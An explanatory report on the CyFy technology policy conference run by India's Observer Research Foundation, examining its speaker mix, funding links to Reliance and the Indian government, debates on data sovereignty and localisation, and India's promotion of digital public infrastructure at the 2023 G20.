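# CyFy as a Global South venue for digital and AI governance

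## What CyFy is and who takes part

CyFy is a technology policy conference in New Delhi. The Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank, founded it in 2013. Each edition brought together ministers, diplomats, company executives, academics and campaigners for about three days. They discussed how states should behave in cyberspace, who may set the rules for data, which digital systems governments should build for themselves and how to govern artificial intelligence (AI).

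ORF posed these questions from the standpoint of India and the wider Global South, a loose political name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. A common complaint in those countries is that companies and governments elsewhere wrote the rules of digital life without consulting them. India has since held the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, from December 2022 to November 2023, and hosted the AI Impact Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in New Delhi, in February 2026. Several themes of those events had come up at CyFy first. Because of this overlap, it is easy to credit the conference with things the Indian government did, so it helps to know who runs and funds CyFy and who gets to speak there.

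### From cyber security to technology at large

The 2013 and 2014 conferences covered cyber security and internet governance, the rules and institutions that keep the shared parts of the internet running. By 2017 the scope was wider, and the Observer Research Foundation (2017) organized the conference around five "pillars": relations between governments in cyberspace, technology and society, the digital economy, the "machine age" of robotics and AI, and a scheme to bring in less familiar speakers.

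The 2018 edition ran from 3 to 5 October. Palo Alto Networks' *CyFy*, written by an attendee from a security company, still used the old title, the Indian Conference on Cybersecurity and Internet Governance, but described the conference's subject as technology, security and society. The Observer Research Foundation's *CyFy 2018 Agenda* (2018) lists start-up founders in one session and a lunch discussion among researchers on whether states should promise not to tamper with mass-market software. By 2019, technology, security and society had become the conference's strapline. The Observer Research Foundation's *Agenda* for 14 to 16 October 2019 covers autonomous weapons, smart cities, film production and the treatment of women in start-ups.

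The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) called the 2021 edition of CyFy "The Big Pause". Anurag Thakur, then India's information and broadcasting minister, was one of the speakers. *ORF CyFy 2021* (2021) includes a video of his session but no transcript.

The theme for 26 to 28 October 2022 was "Conform or #Cancel". The opening of the theme statement, the Observer Research Foundation's (ORF) *Conform or #Cancel* (2022), is mostly about the war in Ukraine. ORF argued that the war had shown that owners' politics drive all digital platforms. It said countries were already diversifying their supply chains and should do the same with ideas about technology, through the "questioning of dominant narratives". ORF also asked whether the world needed a "Digital Bretton Woods", after the 1944 conference that designed the postwar financial order. ThePrint's *ORF's 3-day conference kickstarts in New Delhi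 with digital future* (2022), a news agency story from the opening day, gives advance figures of 150 speakers from 37 countries and more than 28 panels.

### Open stage and closed rooms

Ministers usually opened the event. In 2019 Ravi Shankar Prasad, then minister for communications, information technology and law, gave the inaugural keynote. In 2022 Samir Saran, ORF's president and CyFy's founder, interviewed Omar Sultan Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, in the first conversation, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's minister of state for electronics and IT, at the formal inauguration. The event also included panels, ten-minute talks, themed meals, and one-to-one interviews with executives from YouTube, Microsoft and Meta.

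Some CyFy sessions are closed to general attendees. The 2019 agenda marks five sessions "by invitation". The longest was a "Track 1.5" dialogue on cyber issues between India and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which filled most of the first day before general registration opened. Track 1.5 combines Track 1 talks, between governments, with Track 2 talks, between outside experts, so that officials can try out positions without committing their governments. Other closed sessions that year covered police access to data across borders and the Paris Call, an international declaration on security in cyberspace. In 2022 ORF scheduled invitation-only roundtables on cyber-attacks, with European participants, and on electric vehicles. The agendas show that these meetings were scheduled but don't list guests or outcomes.

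ORF also helped people attend through its 2017 "New Voices" scheme, which offered full financial support to experts invited for their research, advocacy or civic work, with particular attention to women from the Global South. It published a journal, *Digital Debates*, alongside the conference. The journal's essays are better evidence of what CyFy contributors believed than panel listings are, because an essay has to reach a conclusion.

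The panel descriptions in the 2022 CyFy programme consist largely of the organisers' questions. The programme contains no answers, votes or joint statements, and a listed name does not prove that the person attended. Main-hall panels lasted about fifty minutes with five or six people on stage, which left each person eight to ten minutes.

ORF also held CyFy Africa in Tangier, Morocco, in May 2018 and June 2019, with six pillars instead of the five used in Delhi. Moroccan government bodies co-hosted both meetings. In one way, having an African government as co-host supports CyFy's claim to be a Global South venue more strongly than anything in Delhi does. It also means that a second state had an interest in the agenda.

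### How much of the Global South was on stage

One way to test the Global South label is to count speakers by the country of their institution. The table does this, moderators included, for the three 2022 panels closest to the governance of data, public digital systems and AI. These panels dealt with cross-border data flows, the "digital G20" and AI ethics. The data come from the web version of the programme, the Observer Research Foundation's *Agenda* (2022). The PDF version, the Observer Research Foundation's *Conform or #Cancel*, is missing some lines of text but lists the same names for these panels.

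| Country of institution | Data flows | Digital G20 | AI ethics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| UN Development Programme, India office | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Switzerland | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| France | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Singapore | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 |

Two entries are judgement calls. The agenda lists Karthik Nachiappan under Canada, although his institution is the National University of Singapore. Prajakta Kuwalekar appears under India but worked for the Digital Public Goods Alliance, an international body. Institution is a rough proxy for where someone comes from, since people from developing countries also work in Washington and Geneva.

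Even so, only seven of the seventeen speakers worked in the Global South, all of them in India. No speaker came from an institution in Africa, Latin America, the Pacific or any other developing country in Asia. The AI ethics panel had four speakers based in Europe and one in the United States.

The rest of the 2022 programme was only somewhat broader. It includes speakers from Bangladesh, Bhutan, Indonesia, Myanmar and Sri Lanka, and five from institutions in Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Tunisia and Zimbabwe, though the speaker from Zimbabwe appears only in the web version. The speaker from Kenya had a dinner session, the one from Tunisia a lunch session and the one from Nigeria a slot at ten in the evening. The programme lists no one from Latin America. The 2019 agenda seldom gives countries, so speakers can't be counted properly by country, but that edition seems to have reached further. It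 included a senior Brazilian politician, a Brazilian disarmament diplomat, the head of the Afghan state film body and the director of a start-up hub in Kigali.

It is therefore fair to call CyFy a "Global South venue" based on the questions ORF chose to ask, but judging by who answered them in 2022, it was closer to an Indian venue with mostly Western guests, at least on data, the G20 and AI.

### ORF, Reliance and the government

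ORF began in 1990 as an initiative of Reliance Industries, the Ambani family's conglomerate, according to GIGA (2018), a German research institute's study of India's foreign policy think tanks. The Caravan's *Readiness and Reliance* (2019) traces ORF's origins to the late 1980s, when the company's founder, Dhirubhai Ambani, wanted a newspaper to counter hostile coverage in the *Indian Express*. He ended up with the *Observer of Business and Politics*, under an editor he trusted, R. K. Mishra, who also became ORF's founder chairman.

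The money still comes largely from the same place. GIGA put ORF's income for 2017 at 322 million rupees, foreign and domestic, with 57 per cent from Reliance and about 4 per cent from the foreign ministry. For later years there is the Observer Research Foundation's *Domestic contributions received between January to March 2025*, a list of Indian donors that goes back, quarter by quarter, to 2016. Adding up the quarters gives these totals, in millions of rupees, for financial years that start in April:

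| Year | All domestic donors | Reliance Industries | Reliance share | Foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 168 | 145 | 86% | 0 |
| 2022–23 | 234 | 170 | 73% | 17 |
| 2023–24 | 311 | 170 | 55% | 52 |
| 2024–25 | 370 | 225 | 61% | 16 |

These shares are not directly comparable with GIGA's 57 per cent because the list omits foreign donors, whose money GIGA's figure includes. The MacArthur Foundation, for example, gave ORF $500,000 in 2024 and another $50,000 in 2026 for work on AI and inclusion, according to the foundation's *Observer Research Foundation*. The kind of money matters as much as the amount. Reliance gives core funding, which ORF can spend on salaries and rent, while almost everyone else funds particular projects. Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Uber are listed as project donors between 2016 and 2018, and all five had people on stage at CyFy in 2019 or 2022.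 The declarations do not name the projects, so they don't show whether any of this money went to the conference.

CyFy had outside backers. The 2017 page lists the Hewlett Foundation, the Bombay Stock Exchange, Britain's foreign ministry and the Council of Europe. KAS's *CyFy India* notes that a German political foundation supported a panel on influence operations at another edition.

Reliance has a commercial interest in what CyFy discusses because it owns Jio, India's largest mobile operator. At the 2022 event, Reliance's head of communications moderated the session on surveillance, someone from the chairman's office moderated the one on drones, and the chief executive of its charitable arm spoke about start-ups. The partnership extends beyond technology. In May 2026, Reliance Foundation (2026) and ORF presented a joint study of development work in 3,000 Indian villages.

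ORF is tied to the state more through people and events than through grants. The 2017 CyFy page lists Gulshan Rai as national cybersecurity coordinator in the prime minister's office, and the 2019 agenda lists him as a distinguished fellow of ORF. Kartikeya (2023), in *Is India's government purposely curbing liberal think tanks?*, described ORF as close to the foreign policy apparatus. The foreign ministry co-hosts and helps to fund ORF's largest event, the Raisina Dialogue on geopolitics, and the foreign minister's son heads ORF's American branch. Kartikeya contrasted ORF with the Centre for Policy Research, another Delhi think tank, which lost its licence to receive foreign money in 2023 and could not pay salaries. According to the World Economic Forum's *Observer Research Foundation (ORF)*, one of ORF's aims is to "give direction to Indian foreign policy".

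No formal reply from ORF to the reporting on its funding has come to light. The closest is a comment from Manoj Joshi, one of its distinguished fellows, quoted by Sarkar in *Brookings Demystified*. Joshi said that think tanks differ from news organisations because they "play an advocacy role", and that some may strongly support the government's view on an issue while others are non-partisan. Alok Bansal, a director of the India Foundation, a think tank with links to the ruling party, defended ORF more bluntly. He told Kartikeya that if ORF was the government's favourite, "then it has been every government's favorite". This defence has some merit, since ORF has worked under governments of different parties. ORF also publishes the names of its Indian donors and the exact amounts they give.

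This evidence makes it unwise to treat a CyFy agenda as a view from Indian civil society, independent of the country's largest company and its foreign ministry, although none of it shows Reliance or a ministry choosing a topic or removing a speaker. ORF's influence on policy is just as hard to establish. GIGA credits ORF with helping to devise India's policy towards BRICS, the grouping of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, but warns that a think tank's visibility is not a measure of its impact on policy.

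Carnegie India, the local centre of an American think tank, organises a similar conference in Delhi, the Global Technology Summit, which India's foreign ministry co-hosts. Carnegie India has drawn similar questions, and The Wire has examined its links to Indian industry and government. The CyFy agendas of 2019 and 2022 list ministers as speakers but no ministry as co-host. In that respect, CyFy had less formal government involvement than Carnegie's summit or ORF's own Raisina Dialogue.

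### After October 2022

Biographies of Samir Saran, including the Lowy Institute's, still call CyFy annual, but searches turn up no edition for 2023, 2024 or any later year. In May 2024, the menu on the Observer Research Foundation (ORF)'s *Expert Speak* pages still listed both CyFy and CyFy Africa among the organisation's forums. Two years later, a shorter menu listed the Raisina Dialogue and newer events in Cape Town and Yerevan but not CyFy, although it ended with a "See More" link. No notice of closure has appeared. ORF may have dropped the series, paused it or merged it into something else.

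The last known CyFy ended on 28 October 2022, about a month before India took over the G20 presidency and more than three years before the 2026 AI summit. Its speakers could make proposals for the presidency but could not assess it.

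## Data sovereignty and cross-border data flows

When someone in India or Kenya sends a message or pays through an app, the record often ends up on a server in another country. Data sovereignty is the claim that a state may set the rules for data generated by people within its borders. Data localisation laws are one way to act on that claim. They make companies store or process some data inside the country, or limit sending it abroad. A state can assert sovereignty over data without requiring local storage, and several CyFy panels discussed whether India should require it.

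### The argument from "data colonialism"

*Sovereignty in a 'Datafied' World* (Basu, 2021), a policy brief published by ORF, sets out the argument at length. Arindrajit Basu worked at the Centre for Internet and Society, another Indian research group, so the brief isn't an official ORF position.

The argument is that people in developing countries generate huge amounts of data by using online services, and that a few foreign companies, mostly Western, turn this data into profit and market power at the users' expense. Critics call this "data colonialism". Governments might respond with competition law, data-sharing duties or local storage rules, but trade agreements that guarantee the free flow of data can forbid some of these responses before a country has worked out which it needs. On this view, developing countries should keep their freedom to regulate, which trade negotiators call "policy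 space", while their digital industries and laws are still young.

This is a case for keeping options open, but it doesn't show that any particular option, including localisation, is a good one. Basu accepts this, and calls data sovereignty "a broad vision, and not a specific policy prescription".

Basu's model is the 1950s campaign by newly independent countries for permanent sovereignty over their natural resources. They claimed it because they thought international law favoured foreign investors. The resulting doctrine, adopted in 1962, let states expropriate foreign companies only in the public interest and with compensation. India helped to shape it and later used it in negotiations on investment, climate change and the law of the sea. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a country that exports its oil no longer has it, while a company can copy data without using it up, so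 the dispute over data is about who gets access and who profits.

CyFy held panels titled "Whose Data Is It Anyway?" in both 2018 and 2019. In the 2018 agenda, the Observer Research Foundation noted that several parts of the Indian government wanted localisation, and asked whether data-sharing agreements between countries could replace it. In the 2019 agenda, it asked whether the "fixation" on localisation was premature, whether data could be a public good, and whether India could "reimagine first principles of data governance" as guidelines for the developing world. It also noted that the Indian state has an "overwhelming role" in collecting and holding data, which complicates the colonial picture.

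For its 2022 panel on cross-border data flows, the Observer Research Foundation asked how the debate could accommodate countries that had not yet written data protection laws, and whether platforms should share their gains with users. It also asked whether a global deal could leave room for "minor local variations".

In the conference journal, *Digital Debates* (2019, edited by Saran and Sukumar), Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the news site Medianama, sharply objected that governments had come to see data as a national asset "as opposed to an individual right". If a community's data belongs to the nation, a ministry or a national company controls it, and the people it describes have no more say than before. Basu raises a related problem with "community data", an idea popular with Indian policymakers. A government committee suggested that the users of a ride-hailing app might count as a community,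 although they share no identity or purpose.

### India at the G20 and the World Trade Organization

Basu divides India's data diplomacy into three "pillars". One is to use data for development at home by regulating multinational companies. Another is to resist international rules on digital trade that India considers unfair. The last is security, as when India banned more than 200 Chinese apps after border clashes with China in June 2020.

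The trade dispute began at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 1998 its members set up a work programme on electronic commerce and temporarily agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. They have repeatedly renewed that promise, over objections from India and South Africa that it costs poorer countries revenue. The work programme achieved little, and in December 2017 more than 70 members started separate talks, the Joint Statement Initiative. By 2021 the group had 86 members, which accounted for over 90 per cent of world trade.

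India objected to the format of the talks as well as their content. The main WTO body decides by consensus, so India can block a rule there, but it can't block one in a group it hasn't joined. In February 2021 India and South Africa argued that the group could not bring its results into WTO law without the agreement of all members. Basu considers this argument legally correct but reports that the talks continued.

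The G20 summit in Osaka in June 2019 strengthened the group. Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, promoted "data free flow with trust", and a declaration launched the Osaka Track, a process to support international rules on data flows. The United States, the European Union and China signed the declaration, but India, Indonesia and South Africa did not. Vijay Gokhale, then India's foreign secretary, explained that rules made outside the WTO's General Council would give emerging economies less say.

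India's claim to speak for those economies was only partly justified. Indonesia had joined the separate WTO talks, saying it disagreed on substance but wanted to be a bridge between rich and poor countries. China and the Philippines joined too. These governments evidently thought they could protect their interests better from inside the talks.

India was also more flexible than its speeches suggested. In October 2019, during talks on the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a large Asian trade agreement, it blocked the chapter on electronic commerce. A few days later it accepted the chapter in exchange for exceptions for public policy and "essential security interests". Under the final text, no other member may dispute a country's use of the security exception for data flows. India left the agreement for other reasons, but the episode suggests that it could accept a commitment to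 open data flows if it could decide for itself when to make exceptions. Basu recommended this approach for future deals and expected talks with the EU, Britain and the United States to test it. The brief appeared before any of those talks had finished.

### The law India wrote at home

When Basu wrote, India had only a data protection bill. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act followed in 2023, and the government issued detailed rules in November 2025. They restrict data transfers abroad much less than one might expect from India's diplomacy.

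Under Rule 15, companies may send personal data to any country the government has not restricted. In a September 2026 legal column, *The DPDP cross-border transfer rules aren't live yet*, Dhumal calls this a "negative list" and considers it deliberately more permissive than European law, which requires safeguards or an official finding that the destination protects data adequately. India had not named any restricted countries by then.

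Localisation requirements remain in particular sectors. The central bank still requires companies to keep payment data in India. Storyboard18's *Govt notifies final DPDP Rules* reports that Rule 13 also requires "significant data fiduciaries", a class of data handlers with extra duties, to localise any categories of data that the government specifies. In *Data localisation is not a binary question*, Tampi advised firms outside banking, finance and insurance that they face no blanket requirement.

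Most of this is not yet in force. Hogan Lovells' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force* gives 13 May 2027 as the start date for the rules on transfers and on significant data fiduciaries. The government was still adjusting the scheme in October 2026. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) covers an order issued that month on data audits and on consent for children and people with disabilities.

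India fought for policy space abroad, then chose not to use it for most data. This is consistent with Basu's argument and counts against critics who treat data sovereignty as another name for localisation. Companies still face the risk that the government could block a data transfer route by issuing a notification.

### A police request, followed by each route

To judge the case for localisation, suppose police in Pune are investigating extortion. The victim and the suspect both live in India, but an American company holds their messages on a server in the United States.

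The traditional route is a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which two governments gather evidence for each other. Indian police send a request through their government to the US Justice Department, whose lawyers check it against US law and ask a US judge for a warrant. The company gives the messages to the American authorities, who forward them to India. Basu calls this process "glacial" and finds it unfair that Indian police must satisfy American law when the crime, suspect and victim are all Indian. One merit of the process is that a judge with no stake in the case reviews the request.

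The CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, allows the United States to sign agreements that let other governments' investigators send orders for data directly to American companies. At CyFy 2019, the Observer Research Foundation held a closed breakfast on the prospects for an India–US agreement, modelled on the one between the United States and Britain. Under such an agreement, the Pune police could send an American company an order issued under Indian law, and the company could reply without waiting for an American judge or moving its servers. To qualify, India would have to satisfy the United States that its laws protect privacy and that a court or other independent authority reviews the orders. However, Basu wrote in 2021 that Indian agencies could get personal information without oversight by judges or parliament. The agreement would also do more to speed up investigations than to strengthen India's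 sovereignty, because India would depend on American approval.

Under localisation, the company would have to keep the messages in India. The police could serve an order on its Indian office, and the data would be within physical reach of an Indian court. But the company would still be American, and US law might forbid it to give the contents of messages to a foreign government, so it could face contradictory orders from two countries. Basu concedes that localisation doesn't fully solve this problem and values it partly as leverage to push the United States towards a fairer system for sharing data. Localisation works better for records that no foreign law protects, or when the company is Indian. If the messages have end-to-end encryption, none of these routes will make them readable, because the company doesn't hold the keys.

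Governments can also require access to data without dictating where it is stored. *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures* (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023), a study for the OECD, found 12 such measures in place by 2022. Brazil, for example, requires payment companies to give regulators access to their data without requiring local storage. The 2018 CyFy panel had suggested a similar principle, that access should depend on the location of the user rather than the data. An access rule would not resolve the conflict with American law in the Pune police's case, but it would spare companies the cost of extra servers.

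### What localisation costs

The most quoted estimate of that cost is 15 to 55 per cent. The World Bank's *Moving toward an outcome-based approach for digital sovereignty* gives this as the increase in data hosting costs under strict localisation, especially for small and medium-sized enterprises. The original finding is narrower. It comes from an online questionnaire completed by 85 firms in 32 countries in May and June 2022. On average, the firms expected their total data management costs, including equipment and lawyers, to rise by about 16 per cent if they had to store data locally but could still send it abroad, and by about 55 per cent if they could not send it abroad.

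The higher figure depends heavily on one assumption. Eight per cent of firms said that a ban on transfers would stop them operating internationally, and the OECD study assigned a cost increase of 500 per cent to firms that would stop their activities. If these are the same firms, they contribute about 40 of the 55 percentage points, and the other firms expected an average increase of about 16 per cent, roughly the same as for local storage alone. The survey is therefore better evidence that a transfer ban would stop some firms operating internationally than that it would raise a typical firm's costs by half.

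The claim about small businesses is based on interviews by Del Giovane and colleagues with 11 companies in payments, cloud computing and air travel, most of them headquartered in G7 countries. The companies said that local servers need their own security measures and staff, and that providers pass on the cost, offer fewer services or leave. They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the reasoning is plausible because small firms rent their computing and payment systems from large ones.

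The interviews also suggest that India may not be a model for smaller countries. Companies said they would stay in a large market despite the costs but might leave a small one, so India can probably impose localisation without losing its cloud providers, while Sri Lanka or Rwanda may not be able to.

The Global Solutions Initiative (2026) cites OECD and WTO modelling in which world GDP rises by 1.77 per cent if every economy allows data to flow freely with safeguards. The gain can exceed 4 per cent in low and lower-middle-income economies, which challenges the view that open data flows mainly benefit rich countries. A defender of data sovereignty could reply that a rise in GDP doesn't show how the gain is divided between platforms and their users.

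India might also question the research because supporters of one side in the dispute commissioned much of it, though that doesn't make the numbers wrong. Japan paid for the 2023 OECD study, and METI, Japan's trade ministry, describes an earlier OECD survey of localisation laws as part of the Osaka Track, which India had refused to join.

The benefits of localisation are no better established. The OECD reports that about 43 per cent of firms in the same questionnaire said local storage does not improve privacy or security, and 54 per cent said it does not lead to more domestic innovation. Many others were unsure. The World Bank paper argues that protecting people depends on good regulation, enforcement and technical security, not on where the server is.

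### Surveillance and "cyber sovereignty"

The Indian government can more easily reach data that an American company can't move out of India, a concern Basu took seriously. When Basu wrote, a parliamentary committee was considering a data protection bill that would have exempted government agencies whenever the government thought it "necessary or expedient", a looser test than the "necessary and proportionate" standard in human rights law. According to Mondaq's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025 Notified*, Rule 23 of the new rules lets the government require any company that handles personal data to supply information by a deadline. The rule takes effect in May 2027.

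One reply is that data stored abroad can be spied on too. Jiang and Belli (2024), in *Contesting Digital Sovereignty*, trace much of the interest in digital sovereignty among Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa to 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. The EU's highest court later restricted data transfers to the United States because American surveillance law did not protect Europeans' privacy. But a person's own government can arrest them, which a foreign intelligence agency usually can't. Basu proposes reforming India's surveillance laws and letting the constitution limit what sovereignty permits. Basu's paper, published by a think tank whose largest donor owns Jio, also warns against solutions that take power from foreign technology giants only to hand it to Indian ones.

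CyFy held sessions specifically on surveillance. In the 2019 session "The Cloud State and I", ORF asked whether new technologies were helping the state reassert control over the individual. The 2022 session "I've Got My Eyes on You" covered spying by both governments and companies. ORF suggested that necessity and proportionality should govern both, then asked whether surveillance might be "value neutral", with its ethics depending on who is watching. Pahwa argued less tentatively in a 2019 essay that the Indian state was using a single identity number to link separate databases and profile its citizens.

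Trisha Ray, an ORF researcher who chaired CyFy in 2022, criticised the vocabulary of the debate in *The quest for cyber sovereignty is dark and full of terrors* (Ray, 2020). Ray pointed out that "cyber sovereignty" can mean either taking back control from technology companies or giving the state sole power to define people's digital rights, which can lead to internet shutdowns and censorship. A government can win support for the first and use it to pursue the second. Ray found "digital colonialism" equally imprecise, because China is one of the supposed colonisers but not part of the global North, and platforms exploit Americans and Chinese people too.

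In the essay, Ray argued mainly that countries want control over data for different reasons, and did not reject regulation. Indian campaigners wanted limits on the government's digital systems, while South Africans were reacting to leaks that had exposed tens of millions of people. If that is right, a single set of "first principles" from India would fit other developing countries badly.

### American platforms and Chinese technology

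Complaints at CyFy about foreign platforms mainly concerned American companies. Another argument at the conference was that India belonged to a camp of democracies that needed protection from China.

In 2021 a CyFy panel discussed "Technology Cooperation in an Era of Gated Globalisation". ORF America's *CyFy 2021* (2021) describes this as an era in which countries balance security against prosperity and rely on trusted, "likeminded" partners. Two of the four speakers came from Washington think tanks. In a speech at the same conference, the Australian Foreign Minister said that Australia, India, Japan and the United States shared "the same vision and values" for the digital world (*Observer Research Foundation conference CyFy 2021*, 2021). The speech does not name China. It mentions that ORF had received an Australian government grant for a technology project with Sydney University.

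The 2022 programme used blunter language. In its description of one dinner session, ORF called "Red Tech" a "spectre" haunting the digital world and asked how "open societies" should band together against it. ORF used the term to mean hardware, software and rules shaped by the Communist Party of China. Another panel, on the security of communications networks, was titled "Hidden Dragon: Red Threats and Blackouts".

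Earlier editions had given more room to speakers with ties to Russia or China. In 2018 CyFy held a panel of Russian speakers on Russia's digital future. In 2019 a former managing director of China's sovereign wealth fund spoke twice, once in a session on whether emerging economies could find a "third way" between democratic and authoritarian capitalism. The 2020 India-China border clashes are the obvious explanation for the change, although the programmes contain no stated reason.

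A country can consistently hold both positions, since it may want to depend less on both American platforms and Chinese equipment. The claim to speak for developing countries is more problematic. On data flows, countries did not split along CyFy's line between open and closed societies. China signed the Osaka Track alongside the United States, while India, Indonesia and South Africa stayed out. Ray reports that at a UN working group on cyber security in February 2020, South Africa, India and the Philippines raised concerns about state sovereignty similar to those of Russia and China.

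Jiang and Belli describe South Africa as combining Chinese or European equipment with American platforms and its own data protection law, "like many other developing countries". In South-East Asia, governments with very different political systems try to keep data moving between their countries. Denise Wong, Singapore's deputy data protection commissioner, told a 2026 conference that each country's approach has to reflect its own values and economic interests (LaCasse, 2026, *Global push for 'digital sovereignty' risks complicating global data flows, innovation*). *Making global data governance work for developing countries* (Digital Watch, 2019) covers a discussion of data rules by speakers from poorer countries at the UN's 2019 Internet Governance Forum. Its examples of rich-country standards are the American CLOUD Act and European privacy law.

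Some people in developing countries share CyFy's worry about China. The head of a Kenyan cyber security forum was on the "Red Tech" panel, and Basu argues that both American and Chinese companies have exploited African markets. But a country can be wary of Chinese companies without joining a bloc against them. Few developing countries have had troops killed on a border with China, and many depend on Chinese equipment. The available evidence suggests that they widely share CyFy's complaint about rules written elsewhere, but that its call for open societies to unite against China reflects the interests of India and its partners in Washington, Canberra and Tokyo.

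## Digital public infrastructure, inclusion and the 2023 G20 presidency

A country can depend less on foreign platforms by restricting what they may do with data. India also built systems that its citizens and companies could use instead. These shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange, on which governments and companies build services, are usually called digital public infrastructure (DPI). Astha Kapoor and Ray compare them to railways in *The Sunrise of Digital Public Infrastructure and India's G20 Opportunity*. Kapoor co-founded the Aapti Institute, an Indian research group, and Ray chaired CyFy 2022.

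Digital public goods are open-source software, open data and open standards that any country may reuse, often as parts of digital public infrastructure (DPI). For example, software for running an identity register can be a digital public good, and the register a country runs with it is DPI. ORF used the two terms almost interchangeably at CyFy.

### India's three layers

The identity layer is Aadhaar, a twelve-digit number linked to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. A ration shop can send a customer's number and fingerprint to a central database, which confirms whether they match. India has issued more than 1.3 billion of these numbers. Nikhil Pahwa accused the state of using Aadhaar numbers to link its databases.

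Payments run on the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money between accounts at different banks within seconds. The payer scans a shop's code with any participating app and enters a PIN, and the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) passes the instruction between the two banks. Kapoor and Ray put the number of users at 300 million in September 2022.

The third layer, the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, lets people consent to one institution sending their records to another. The Observer Research Foundation presented it in its 2022 programme as a way to put data "back into the hands of users".

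### A small trader asks for a loan

Suppose a woman who sells hardware in Nagpur wants to borrow 100,000 rupees to buy stock. She has no property to pledge, but most of her customers pay by UPI, so her bank statements show regular sales.

A borrower applies through a lender's app, and the lender asks a consent manager for twelve months of her bank statements. India's central bank licenses these companies, known in Indian finance as account aggregators, to carry permissions between customers, banks and lenders. The request fails if her bank hasn't joined the system or has an old phone number for her. A trader whose customers pay in cash gets little from the system, because her statements don't show her sales.

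The consent manager shows her who wants the records, why, which months they cover and when the permission expires. If she agrees, it creates a signed digital record of her permission. But if the lender asks for more than necessary, she can refuse only by giving up a loan she needs.

Her bank checks the permission and releases the statements in encrypted form, so the consent manager can't read them when passing them on. The bank's system may be down at that moment. The statements may also make her business look smaller than it is if some customers pay into her husband's account.

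The lender then decrypts the statements and estimates her income. It may refuse her or charge a high rate, and the consent record doesn't show how it weighed her sales. The time limit stops new transfers, but the lender already has a copy, and she can't check whether the lender deletes it.

The system therefore gives her some control over who receives her records, but almost none over what the recipients conclude from them. This is still better than handing over printed statements or an online banking password.

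### What CyFy asked in October 2022

ORF scheduled two CyFy sessions on these systems about five weeks before India took over the G20 presidency. On 26 October, a panel discussed whether India could now export its digital systems and how it should use the presidency to shape rules that suited emerging economies. The next day's panel, "Making User-Citizens the Core of the Digital G20", discussed how the G20 could help build, finance and deploy digital public goods "within the grouping and beyond".

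In its panel descriptions, ORF took for granted that India was a leader in the field and that digital public goods helped countries withstand geopolitical shocks. It did not address whether Aadhaar had excluded anyone from welfare, or whether other countries should want what India was offering.

The speakers were unlikely to raise it either. Sanjay Anandaram of iSPIRT, a software industry group that helped design India's systems, spoke on 26 October and moderated on 27 October. The other speakers included representatives of an Indian industry association, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and the Digital Public Goods Alliance, but no privacy or welfare campaigners.

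### What the G20 adopted

The G20's digital ministers met in Bengaluru on 19 August 2023. Their *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023) describes digital public infrastructure (DPI) as "a set of shared digital systems" that should be secure and able to work together. These systems can use open standards and should give people across society fair access to public or private services. They operate under laws that protect rights and competition.

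The ministers left the definition loose. They called DPI an "evolving concept" that might include systems without these characteristics, and said countries could use a different term for it.

The G20 (2023) also attached a framework, which it called "voluntary and suggested". The framework divides DPI into technology, governance and community, and sets out twelve principles, including privacy, ways to handle complaints and protection of intellectual property. DPI's basic functions in the framework are identification, payments and data sharing, which match India's three layers. The software may be open-source or proprietary, and a system need not be publicly owned to qualify, because "public" can refer to public benefit and access.

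Three weeks later, in New Delhi, the G20 leaders welcomed the framework and India's plan for a Global Digital Public Infrastructure Repository, an online collection of systems that countries choose to share. They only took note of India's proposed One Future Alliance, which was meant to give low and middle-income countries training, technical help and "adequate funding support". In diplomatic language, taking note of a proposal acknowledges it without endorsing it. The leaders named no sum and no donor for the Alliance. In November 2023 India opened the repository and pledged $25 million to a separate fund for DPI in developing countries.

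The G20 had thus partly answered CyFy's question about building and deploying these systems, but had committed no money. India also made a concession, as both texts support "data free flow with trust", the slogan of the Osaka Track, which India had refused to join in 2019. However, the texts add that countries' own laws still apply.

### Where the policy came from

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) was already Indian government policy when CyFy discussed it in October 2022, so the G20's adoption of a definition ten months later is weak evidence of CyFy's influence. Lokmat Times' *India lists priorities ahead of assuming G20 Presidency* (2022) quotes a foreign ministry statement of 13 September that includes DPI among the likely priorities. Kapoor and Ray cite the same statement and call the choice unsurprising. Open's *Inside India's Digital Revolution* reports that Prime Minister Narendra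 Modi had promoted India's "public digital infrastructure" at a technology fair in France in 2021.

ORF published a paper, *The G20 Digital Economy Agenda for India* (2022), in the same month as the ministry's statement. The paper shows that ORF was working on the subject before CyFy, but it doesn't show that officials took the idea from ORF. Other think tanks were also interested in the subject. Carnegie India (2023) reported that its 2022 summit included closed-door discussions of payment systems and digital public goods.

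*Decoding the G20 Consensus on Digital Public Infrastructure* (Chaudhuri, 2023) gives the fullest account of the negotiations. After the working group's first meeting, in February 2023, few expected agreement. In April, officials and experts thought a loosely worded paragraph was the best India could hope for. By the third meeting, in June, nineteen of the twenty delegations were close to a consensus. Chaudhuri attributes this to the Indian government, dozens of bilateral meetings, and help from UNDP and the World Bank.

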